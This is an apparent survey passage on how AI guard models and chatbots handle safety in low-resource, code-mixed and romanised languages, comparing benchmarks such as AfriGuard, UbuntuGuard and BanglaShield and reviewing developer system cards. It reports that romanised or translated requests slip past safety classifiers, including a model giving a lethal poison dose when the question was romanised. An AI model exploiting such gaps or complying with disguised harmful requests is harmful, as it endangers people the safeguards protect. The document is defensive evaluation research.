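| Messages | Below 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
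| English, harmful | 1 | 2 | 7 | 40 | 50 |
| English, harmless | 60 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Translated, harmful | 3 | 7 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Translated, harmless | 85 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The developers choose a threshold of 0.6, at which the guard misses 10 harmful messages in English and flags 5 harmless ones. In translation, every message above the lowest band drops by one band. At the same threshold, the guard then misses 3 + 7 + 40 = 50 harmful messages, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. It flags only one harmless message, so a tester who looked only at false alarms would think the guard had improved. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for this language restores the English error rates exactly.

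*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found a similar shift inside small general-purpose models, where a harmfulness score computed from their internal activity was lower for harmful requests in low-resource languages. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

Other models also lose some of the separation. Du and colleagues set a threshold for each model so that 95% of the answers it was confident enough to give in English were right. At the same thresholds, only 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, which is about twice the error rate in English. The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Across all task types and languages, this mismatch was worst for safety tasks in Swahili.

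Setting new thresholds with 200 labelled examples per language raised accuracy to 94.7% on average. But a threshold strict enough for 95% accuracy in Tamil accepted only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English. The models had also become worse at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, found a similar trade-off when sorting news in 16 African languages by topic. With one threshold for all languages, 79.5% of the labels their system assigned automatically to Somali articles were correct. A separate Somali threshold raised this to 94.4%, but also increased the share of Somali articles passed to a person from 9.5% to 43%. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. Classifying harmful text may require more, since people disagree more about harm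 than about whether an article is about sport.

Changing the threshold also helps little when a guard model assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guard models but their confidence is less reliable. If a guard gives a harmful text a score near zero, any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much harmless text.

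### Missed harm and false alarms in African languages

The October 2026 test, *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 1,000 test prompts in each. xAI's Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then two harmless and two harmful requests for each. In one scenario, fraudsters in Goma pose as the UN refugee agency. A harmless request asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for a phishing email.

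Three native speakers labelled each English request as safe or unsafe. Google Translate then translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the translations and checked that they kept the original intent. All three labellers agreed on about 99% of the requests, which is unusually high for judgements about harm. This is probably because the team asked Grok for requests that were either benign or extremely dangerous. The test contains few borderline cases, so it should be easy.

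Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% F1 or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, because half of the requests are harmful and F1 here is an average over the safe and unsafe classes. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 53.1%, and its 27-billion-parameter version scored lower.

Two guards with the same poor score can fail in opposite ways. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a guard that flags 20 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones has an average F1 of 0.51. A guard that flags 95 of the harmful ones and 80 of the harmless ones has the same score, but would make a chatbot almost unusable. In AfriGuard, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guard models tended to over-flag. A lower threshold might improve Llama Guard, but it would make an over-flagging model worse.

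Naming the type of harm was much harder, even for the strongest general-purpose models. Choosing among ten categories, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54% F1 in the African languages, and no guard model averaged more than 33%. The guard models may have scored lower partly because they were trained on different categories. But no model of either kind scored above 17% on "ethical and moral risk", which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. Azime and colleagues took this category from a proposal for an African AI safety agenda, and their other sources do not include it.

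### Safe by accident

Azime and colleagues also studied how general-purpose models answered the requests. Many answers were what they call incidental non-assistance: the model gives no harmful help, but only because its answer is incoherent, incomplete, off-topic or in the wrong language. This largely overlaps with the deflections in TukaBench. AfriGuard gives no credit for it, so a model has to show that it recognised the danger. An LLM judge scored the answers, and the averages out of 100 were:

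| Model | Safety, English → African | Language quality, English → African |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 → 96.7 | 99.0 → 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 → 82.7 | 93.3 → 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 → 46.3 | 67.4 → 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 → 32.2 | 74.1 → 8.4 |

Safety and language quality decline together, most steeply in the small models. A guard model that checks answers would correctly label much of Llama's gibberish as safe, but that label would not mean Llama had refused.

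To count refusals directly, the team trained a small refusal detector that reads a request and its answer. It scored above 90% F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. However, in the new detector's training and test data, every harmless request comes with a helpful answer and every harmful one with a refusal. The detector could therefore score well by judging only the request. If it does, it will make the worst mistake it could, which is to report a refusal when a model fully complies with a harmful request.

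When the team ran both detectors on real answers from language models, the team's detector counted more refusals in the African languages than the other did. It may work better in those languages, or it may be relying on the requests to classify the answers. Testing it on harmful requests followed by harmful answers would show which explanation is right.

### Checking a conversation against a written policy

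In *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), the guard model instead reads a conversation and a written policy, and has to decide whether the chatbot followed the policy. This lets a hospital in Ghana and a bank in Kenya apply different rules without retraining the guard.

The test is based on questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules, and two other language models wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate produced the versions in ten African languages. The test therefore reflects the experts' knowledge only indirectly, through several stages of machine-written text. Volunteers checked 20 translations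 in each of four languages, and an automatic quality score filtered the rest.

Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose ones. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guard models* | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
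| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 98.5% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 94.2% | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

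These scores aren't comparable with AfriGuard's. F1 here probably covers only the violations, since another guard model, NeMoGuard, scored 1.4%, which would be implausible otherwise. If about half of the conversations break the policy, as the design implies, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67%. When everything is in an African language, CultureGuard does no better than that 67%, and PolyGuard does worse.

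Llama Guard, PolyGuard and CultureGuard also classify text by built-in categories rather than by the policy. A chatbot can break a rule about how to answer the smoking question without saying anything that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. Llama Guard's low English score therefore partly reflects this mismatch, and its further drop in the African languages is better evidence of a language problem. PolyGuard's scores were steady, but it missed more violations in English than in the African languages, possibly because it flags more text in languages it handles less well.

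Most of the general-purpose models did better when the policy was in English. Llama 3.3 scored 87.6% with an English policy and 76.5% with a translated one. An organisation could therefore benefit from writing its rules in English even if its users write in Yoruba. Some of the difference may come from the policy translations, which in several languages received much lower quality scores than the conversations.

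Error rates also vary by language. When everything was translated, models misclassified 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja conversations, though the Nyanja test has only 39 items.

### Guard models built for more languages

Bansal and Mishra's CREST aims to cover many languages while training on only 13. It adds a classification head to XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages. To choose the training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into all 100, averaged XLM-R's embeddings for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster and translated 30,000 labelled English examples into them.

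CREST's larger version, with about half a billion parameters, averaged 86.3% F1 across six English tests. In 11 low-resource languages outside its training set, its averages ranged from 82.6% (Icelandic) to 86.3% (Javanese). Transfer between languages in the same cluster also worked well. A model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% in Sindhi, slightly more than one trained on Sindhi.

CREST's averages overstate its performance because several of the tests, such as RedTeam-2K, contain only harmful prompts. A guard can't raise a false alarm on such a test, so its precision is always 100%. CREST's F1 of 82.8% on RedTeam-2K in English therefore means that it caught only 71% of the harmful prompts. JailbreakBench is more demanding because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. CREST scored between 69% (Thai) and 78% (Galician) on it across the 11 languages. These scores appear to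 be F1 for the harmful class, in which case a guard that flagged every request would score 67%.

CREST's training data and tests in languages other than English are machine translations, many of them by language models. Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same reading and reasoning questions, and models did better on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the language model's. CREST's performance may therefore drop more outside English than its small reported losses suggest. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected examples, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8%, a weakness Bansal and Mishra acknowledge. The "100 languages" are those XLM-R was pretrained on, which don't include Yoruba, Igbo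 or isiZulu.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained on the target languages directly. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on about 25,000 examples in each of 11 languages, made mostly with Google Translate. The F1 scores for classifying prompts were:

| Languages | F1 |
|---|---|
| In training | English 89.1%, Hindi 88.7%, Gujarati 88.6%, Marathi 88.6%, Telugu 88.1%, Punjabi 88.0%, Kannada 88.0%, Bengali 87.8%, Urdu 87.4%, Malayalam 87.4%, Tamil 87.2% |
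| Not in training | Nepali 83.9%, Assamese 82.9%, Maithili 80.6%, Sanskrit 79.1%, Dogri 76.9%, Konkani 75.3% |

IndicGuard's scores on the trained languages are within two points of each other, and even its Konkani score is far above chance. But the test prompts share a source and translation process with the training prompts, so the results don't show how IndicGuard would handle messages that people actually write. The shared source and process also give IndicGuard an advantage over CultureGuard, which it beats by 5.6 points on average. CultureGuard's training data covers nine languages, and Hindi is the only Indian one.

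Bramhecha and colleagues also claim, based on a test called XSTest, that IndicGuard never flags harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their percentages are consistent only if they counted 449 of the 450 requests as harmful and one as harmless. The standard XSTest has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. IndicGuard flagged about 263 requests in total, so if they used the standard set, it flagged at least 63 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of at least 25%.

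Azime and colleagues' own guard is smaller, with 270 million parameters. It is based on AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on African languages, which they fine-tuned on AfriGuard's training data and additional English examples set in 40 African countries. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but their main comparison is with ShieldGemma 9B, which was close to chance on this test. The test scenarios were not in the training data, but Grok wrote both sets from the same instructions.

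### Do general-purpose models do the job better?

On current tests, good general-purpose models are more accurate than most guard models in low-resource languages. In AfriGuard, the best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model with extra pretraining on African languages, which scored 90.6% at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Commercial models also misclassified far fewer safe and unsafe requests than the guard models did. In UbuntuGuard, when everything was in an African language, the seven general-purpose models averaged 73% and the eight guard models averaged 52%.

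Specialisation itself may not be the cause. AfriGuard compares Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which date from 2024 or earlier, with general-purpose models from 2026 that have probably seen much more text in these languages. UbuntuGuard allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. When everything is in an African language, the 20-billion-parameter guard scores three points higher than the model it was built from, while the 120-billion-parameter guard scores 13 points lower than its own base model. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training reduces large models' flexibility across languages, but two pairs of models are too few to establish that.

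Fine-tuning can also help a general-purpose model. Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on AfriGuard's requests and answers, which raised its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. The test requests closely resemble the training requests, which weakens this result as it does the result for their own guard model.

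Small guards are still cheaper to run. A guard has to process every message, and often has to run again if it also checks the answer, so using DeepSeek, with its 671 billion parameters, would be expensive. CREST runs more than ten times as fast as large guard models and could fit on a phone. For a developer who needs a guard that small, the evidence favours starting from a base model that already works well in the language, then setting the threshold with a few hundred labelled messages from the people who will use it.

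## Code-switched and romanised text

A guard model that works on a language in its usual script can still fail when people type that language in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, October 2026) tested IndicGuard on the same unsafe prompts in both scripts. The model missed 30.3% of them in Bangla script and 62.9% in Latin letters. IndicGuard's training data includes Bangla (also called Bengali), so the extra misses come from the script rather than the language.

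### How people type

*Script Gap* (2025) found that 56% of the messages patients sent to an Indian maternal health organisation were romanised. Language mixing is also common, though the rate depends on who is writing to whom. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages* (Obrocka, Gqaza et al., 2019) found it in about 10% of 182,000 questions to a South African health helpdesk. Counts from *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma et al., 2024) imply that, in two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi, about 40% of 3,719 messages mixed English, Swahili and Sheng, the city's youth slang.

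Romanised spelling is mostly improvised. The Hindi word पिछले means "last", as in "last year". Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, show a harmless sentence about school closures in which different romanisation programs spell this word in four ways. Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains "pic", "hale", "le" and single letters, and it always takes the longest piece that fits:

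| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| pichale | pic + hale |
| pichhale | pic + h + hale |
| pichle | pic + h + le |
| pichhle | pic + h + h + le |

The vocabulary is invented, but real tokenizers also break up unfamiliar words. Here four spellings of one word become four different sequences, two of which contain the English word "hale". A guard that has learned what one spelling means may not recognise the others. A sentence with three such words has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible spellings.

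*Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) found up to 20 spellings of one word in Roman Urdu text messages, and the same person may spell a word differently from one day to the next. People who romanise Arabic or Russian choose Latin letters by sound or appearance, and sometimes use numerals, according to *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization* (2020).

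### Sending text to the wrong classifier

Many systems begin with language identification, guessing a text's language in order to pick a suitable classifier. The script usually makes this easy. Hindi and Urdu, for example, use different scripts, but in Latin letters they look very similar and share many spellings. Benton and colleagues describe a benchmark for Indian languages on which the best systems identified the language of nearly 99% of texts in native script but only about 80% of romanised ones.

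*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight language identification systems on formal, informal and code-switched text. For the languages each system supports, GlotLID's F1 score fell from 95.7% on professionally translated sentences to 71.8% on tweets, and ConLID's fell from 95.5% to 60.5%. The tweets cover far fewer languages than the translations, so informal writing may not explain the whole drop.

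The systems had to name both languages in each code-switched sentence. Most scored close to zero, and the best result was 16%, from OpenLID on Basque mixed with Spanish. They usually identified only one of the two languages, often English. If a system labels "kal subah market closed rahega" (the market will be closed tomorrow morning) as English, the sentence goes to an English classifier that may recognise only "market closed".

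Language detectors can label a message as a language it doesn't contain. In *RideKE* (2025), a collection of Kenyan tweets, the detector labelled 3,288 tweets as Indonesian and only 624 as Swahili. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (Churina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) ran two standard tools on donated chats from Singapore, and one tagged "lemme" (let me) as Slovenian and the other as Italian. A mislabelled message may go to a classifier for the wrong language, or to none if the system skips unsupported languages.

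Sending every message to one multilingual guard avoids the need to identify its language first, but poor language identification may already have affected the guard's training. Developers use language identification software to filter text from the web, and they discard text whose language it can't identify confidently. The cleaner version of MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text, has 1.2 million sentences of romanised Hindi but only 12,000 of romanised Bangla and none of romanised Urdu.

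### Measuring how mixed a text is

The code-mixing index, or CMI, measures how much of a text lies outside its main language. A common version is

CMI = 1 − (words in the most frequent language) / (all words − language-neutral words)

Names, numbers and emoji are language-neutral. "Priya, kal subah market closed rahega" has six words: one name, three Hindi words and two English ones. Its CMI is therefore 1 − 3 / (6 − 1) = 0.4. A sentence in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 0.5.

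The index ignores word order, so "Kal market subah closed rahega" has the same score even though the language changes after every word. A second measure, the I-index, is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes. Without the name, the first sentence has two changes in four pairs (0.5), and the reordered one has four in four (1).

Both measures depend on labelling each word's language correctly, which is difficult in romanised text. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, warns that existing metrics are unreliable on mixed text. Papers also use the name CMI for different measures. In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) define it as the share of replaceable English words that they replaced with Indian-language ones. A sentence entirely in Hindi would score 1 on their index and 0 on the usual one.

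### The same prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts and sorted them into four classes: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. Offensive prompts contain insults or prejudice but don't ask for harmful help. They then used software to produce a romanised and a code-mixed version of every prompt. Because the meaning and label were supposed to stay the same, any difference in results should come from the written form.

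The test set has 2,049 prompts, of which 1,351 are unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe:

| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

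IndicGuard caught 83.6% of the severe prompts in Bangla script but 48.5% when they were romanised, and PolyGuard's rate fell from 83.8% to 55.5%, so missed insults alone don't explain the increase.

The false-positive rates suggest that the three guards failed in different ways. PolyGuard also flagged more safe prompts after romanisation (5.6%, up from 2.3%), so it became worse at separating safe from unsafe text. IndicGuard flagged fewer safe prompts (4.7%, down from 10.6%). Its scores may partly have shifted downwards, in which case a lower threshold would recover some of the loss. Llama Guard's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, despite its apparent improvement on romanised text.

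Code-mixing had much less effect in this test. The software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, each in its own script, and left the rest in Bangla script. The results therefore don't cover mixtures typed entirely in Latin letters, which combine the difficulties of code-mixing and romanisation.

Other studies disagree about how much mixing languages matters. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) found that detectors trained on Hindi to spot made-up answers still worked on Hindi mixed with English. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reported an average performance drop of about 11% on mixed questions, some of them romanised.

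Kabir and colleagues also had the six general-purpose models answer the unsafe prompts. On average, the models complied with 34.0% of harmful and severe prompts when they were romanised and 35.8% when they were in Bangla script. Compliance fell sharply in Command A+ and TigerLLM, but probably because they misunderstood much of the romanised text, not because they were safer. They also responded appropriately to only 25% and 33% of the romanised offensive prompts, where a useful answer was the right response. In the other four models, compliance rose from about 36% to 41% when the prompts were romanised.

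Small differences in these compliance rates are unreliable, because the two LLM judges agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a model had complied, and a third model settled the rest. Individual answers show the effect more clearly. For example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when the question was in Bangla script, but gave a quantity when the same question was romanised.

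Kabir and colleagues suspect that ambiguity is part of the cause, because romanised Bangla doesn't mark vowel length and uses "s" for several letters. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* also found that models accepted more harmful requests in Hindi and Chinese after romanisation. That experiment used formal romanisation systems, so even consistent spelling doesn't remove the problem.

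### What training data a guard needs

The team trained separate versions of BanglaShield to test whether training on one written form helps with another. Each version adds a classifier to MuRIL, an encoder pretrained on Indian languages. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. A guard that labelled every prompt safe would score about 13%.

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
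|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2% | 76.3% | 39.4% |
| Code-mixed | 81.2% | 85.9% | 42.9% |
| Romanised | 44.7% | 34.6% | 80.2% |
| All three | 87.8% | 88.3% | 84.4% |

Training the classifier on Bangla script helps with code-mixed prompts, probably because most of their words are still in Bangla script. It helps far less with romanised prompts, and training on romanised prompts doesn't carry over to Bangla script. This is surprising because the classifier is built on MuRIL, whose pretraining included matching text in native and Latin script.

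A guard for Bangla chats therefore needs labelled examples in both scripts. These can be easy to produce, since software can romanise existing examples and keep their labels. Training on all three forms gave the best results on each of them, although it also used three times as many training examples.

The spelling in those examples matters too. Benton and colleagues describe a language identification system trained on the output of a program that romanised each word in only one way. The system correctly identified the language of 96.0% of texts romanised by the same program but only 80.4% of those romanised by people.

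Benton and colleagues then generated training text with several plausible spellings of each word. This raised F1 on human romanisation from 74.7% to 85.4%, even with a simpler classifier, and adding real romanised text from the web raised it to 88.2%. Developers of guard models could vary spellings in the same way. Kabir and colleagues romanised each prompt only one way, with the same software for training and test data, so BanglaShield would probably do worse on text that people typed.

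### Why BanglaShield's own scores look so good

BanglaShield's miss rate of 1% or less is also partly due to how the team built the test. The test prompts come from the same six collections as the training prompts, and many of these collections contain only safe or only unsafe prompts. In the test set, all 691 prompts from XSafety, BanglaSafe and MultiJail are unsafe, and all 576 from a collection of product reviews are safe. A classifier could therefore label 62% of the test prompts correctly just by recognising the style of these four collections.

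The product reviews are especially easy to recognise because the team used fixed templates to turn them into customer-support questions. They make up 83% of the safe prompts, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on ordinary conversation. BanglaShield did worst on LinguaSafe, which includes all four classes. It chose the right class for 78.3% of the LinguaSafe prompts in Bangla script.

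The comparison with general-purpose models is also uneven. BanglaShield was trained on 7,172 labelled prompts, each in three forms, while the other models were given only the names of the four classes, without definitions. Its lead of more than 40 points in macro-F1 partly reflects this training on how the team separated the classes. A fairer test would use prompts that people had typed themselves, from a collection not used to train BanglaShield.

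### Toxicity detection in Indi-RomCoM

Das and colleagues tested 19 models on instructions that mix English with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Most models correctly labelled fewer than half of the texts as toxic or non-toxic. They conclude that models trained on English safety data struggle to detect harm in mixed language.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the team code-mixed only the labels and explanations, not the toxic texts. The scores are also suspiciously low, because the two labels were meant to be equally common and random guessing should get about half right. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the label, so some models may have lost points for giving the right answer in the wrong language.

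The overall results almost certainly contain an error, because Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical average scores, to the decimal, at every level of mixing. Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy across seven tasks fell from 68.7% in English to 63.4% with light mixing and 61.2% with heavy mixing, so most of the loss came with the first few Indian-language words.

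### Tests on messages people actually sent

Most of these benchmarks use software to mix the languages, which can make a test harder or easier than one built from real chat. Kabir and colleagues show a harmless prompt about asking a seller for help, in which the software replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". Nobody would write that sentence, and a model could fail just because it makes no sense.

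Language models write more fluent mixtures, but these may make tests too easy. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that language models tend to repeat a word in both languages, which may help the model being tested. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* found that models do better on mixtures built on English grammar, which native speakers consider less natural. TukaBench reduced this problem by having bilingual speakers rewrite unnatural drafts.

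Romanisation also causes trouble in tests on real text. In *Script Gap*, models judged the urgency of patients' messages and performed 8.6% worse on romanised ones. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested hate speech detection on about 72,771 Roman Urdu social media comments. The best F1 score was 0.67 with a few examples in the prompt and 0.56 with none, though the models were old ones such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B.

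Private chats pose a further problem because the messages are so short. Singaporean students donated 355,641 messages to Churina and colleagues, who give the share of mixed messages as 22% in one place and over 30% in another. The messages average 4.3 words, compared with nearly 24 in BanglaShield's prompts. When the team asked a language model to translate single messages, it often replied that it lacked context, so they gave it whole conversations instead. A guard that checks one message at a time would have the same problem.

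The Nairobi study tested seven models on whether messages were positive, negative or neutral. Some smaller models scored well overall, but this means little because 94% of the messages were neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would score about 0.91 on the study's F1 measure, which weights each class by its size. The weaker models relied on the English words and often mistranslated the Swahili, where most of the negative sentiment appeared. All seven also misread a chain message that told readers to send it to everyone they loved, calling it positive and not recognising what it was.

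Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, returned to the same groups and compared real messages with versions that GPT-4 had rewritten to reverse their sentiment. Several models had average F1 scores of about 0.9 on the real messages, but these were messages on which both human annotators had agreed. Llama 3 8B gave a usable answer only 37.6% of the time on the rewritten messages. Testing a model on rewritten messages can therefore produce different results from testing it on real ones, even when the rewrites are meant to preserve the tone and slang of real chats.

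Sentiment is a poor substitute for harm because a scam message can have a cheerful tone. Testing a guard model properly on this kind of text would require native speakers to label harmful messages in donated chats, which neither the Nairobi nor the Singapore team did.

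## What developers and public institutes test, and in which languages

Academic teams such as TukaBench's usually test models that are already on sale. Developers can test them before then, and they publish some of the results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a single combined score for how often its model Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests in seven languages, none of them African.

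### Harmful requests in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless. In Anthropic's chat app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless. The company also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of these without a system prompt and 0.34% in the app. Version 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

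OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a row for "Multilingual Safety". The three companies give very different amounts of detail about language:

| Model | Languages named for these tests | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | One rate for all seven |
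| GPT-6 Astra | None | Rates by type of harm |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None ("multiple languages") | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro |

Google reports a change of less than 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that the new model is about as safe as the old one across some set of languages, but not how safe either is. A result reported this way would not reveal the sharp rise in compliance that TukaBench found when English was mixed into requests in African languages.

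The real conversations in OpenAI's test presumably include many languages, but the mix may be skewed. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, which means a person or a program first had to notice them. If OpenAI's monitoring works less well in Hausa than in English, fewer Hausa failures will end up in the test. OpenAI also warns that the cases are deliberately hard, so the error rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

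*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that outsiders should be able to trace a safety claim to a measured behaviour. Someone in India who wants to know how Fable 5.1 behaves in Hindi can't do that, even though Anthropic tested the model in Hindi.

Anthropic's measure also counts as a success any response that did not help with the requested harm, including deflections, which AfriGuard does not count as successes. This difference probably matters little in languages that Fable writes well, but it could matter a great deal in Wolof or Igbo.

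### Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them

Developers test separately for the most serious forms of misuse. The misuse assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has three parts, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on harmful manipulation. No heading in the assessment refers to languages, though individual tests may include several. Anthropic puts its multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, in the capabilities chapter of its system card, separate from the tests of harmful requests. They measure what a model knows in other languages, not whether it refuses harmful requests in them.

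Testing weapons knowledge mainly in English is defensible. A model that can explain a synthesis in Amharic can almost certainly explain it in English, so the English result is close to an upper limit. But the safeguards need testing in Amharic too. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra safeguards, so the public's protection depends largely on those safeguards detecting dangerous requests. Guard models often become less accurate outside English. The harmful-request results for Fable leave out production safeguards such as real-time monitoring, so they can't show whether those safeguards work in Arabic, let alone Amharic.

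OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, has a similar gap. The *Technical report* recommends using the model to classify content against a written policy, not as a chatbot, but the initial multilingual evaluation tests it in a chat setting. UbuntuGuard later tested the recommended use and found much lower scores in African languages than in English.

Manipulation, unlike weapons knowledge, depends on how well the model writes. A model can produce persuasive propaganda in English but not in Hausa, and may become dangerous in Hausa only when its Hausa improves. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations generated from each. Some scenarios involve adapting a government's preferred narrative for new audiences, which in practice often means translating it, but the test's description does not specify any languages.

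### The joint exercise by public institutes

Public institutes have published results for individual languages, though for much older models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by members of an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. Singapore led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

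The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations, and Singapore's institute ran them through both models. An LLM judge decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes also graded the responses, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the judge.

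The published results don't reveal which model is which:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of acceptable responses | 85.1% | 73.7% |
| Every language scored above | 80% | 60% |

Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them. Differences also appeared in languages with more data. On privacy, however, English scored below the top language by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

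Small differences between the languages mean little, because the languages were not all tested on the same prompts. Cantonese speakers translated only 148 prompts and Farsi speakers 248, and neither set included jailbreaking, the hardest category. Vij and colleagues say they may have left languages with partial sets out of the headline figures. Their total of over 6,000 new translations roughly equals nine full sets, so it seems to include prompts that were never translated into these two languages.

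The Cantonese results also provide little evidence about answers in Cantonese. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, 42% entirely in Mandarin, 7% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin, and about 1% in some other way. The other model answered mostly in Mandarin or the mixture. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, but a company could still deploy either one for Cantonese speakers.

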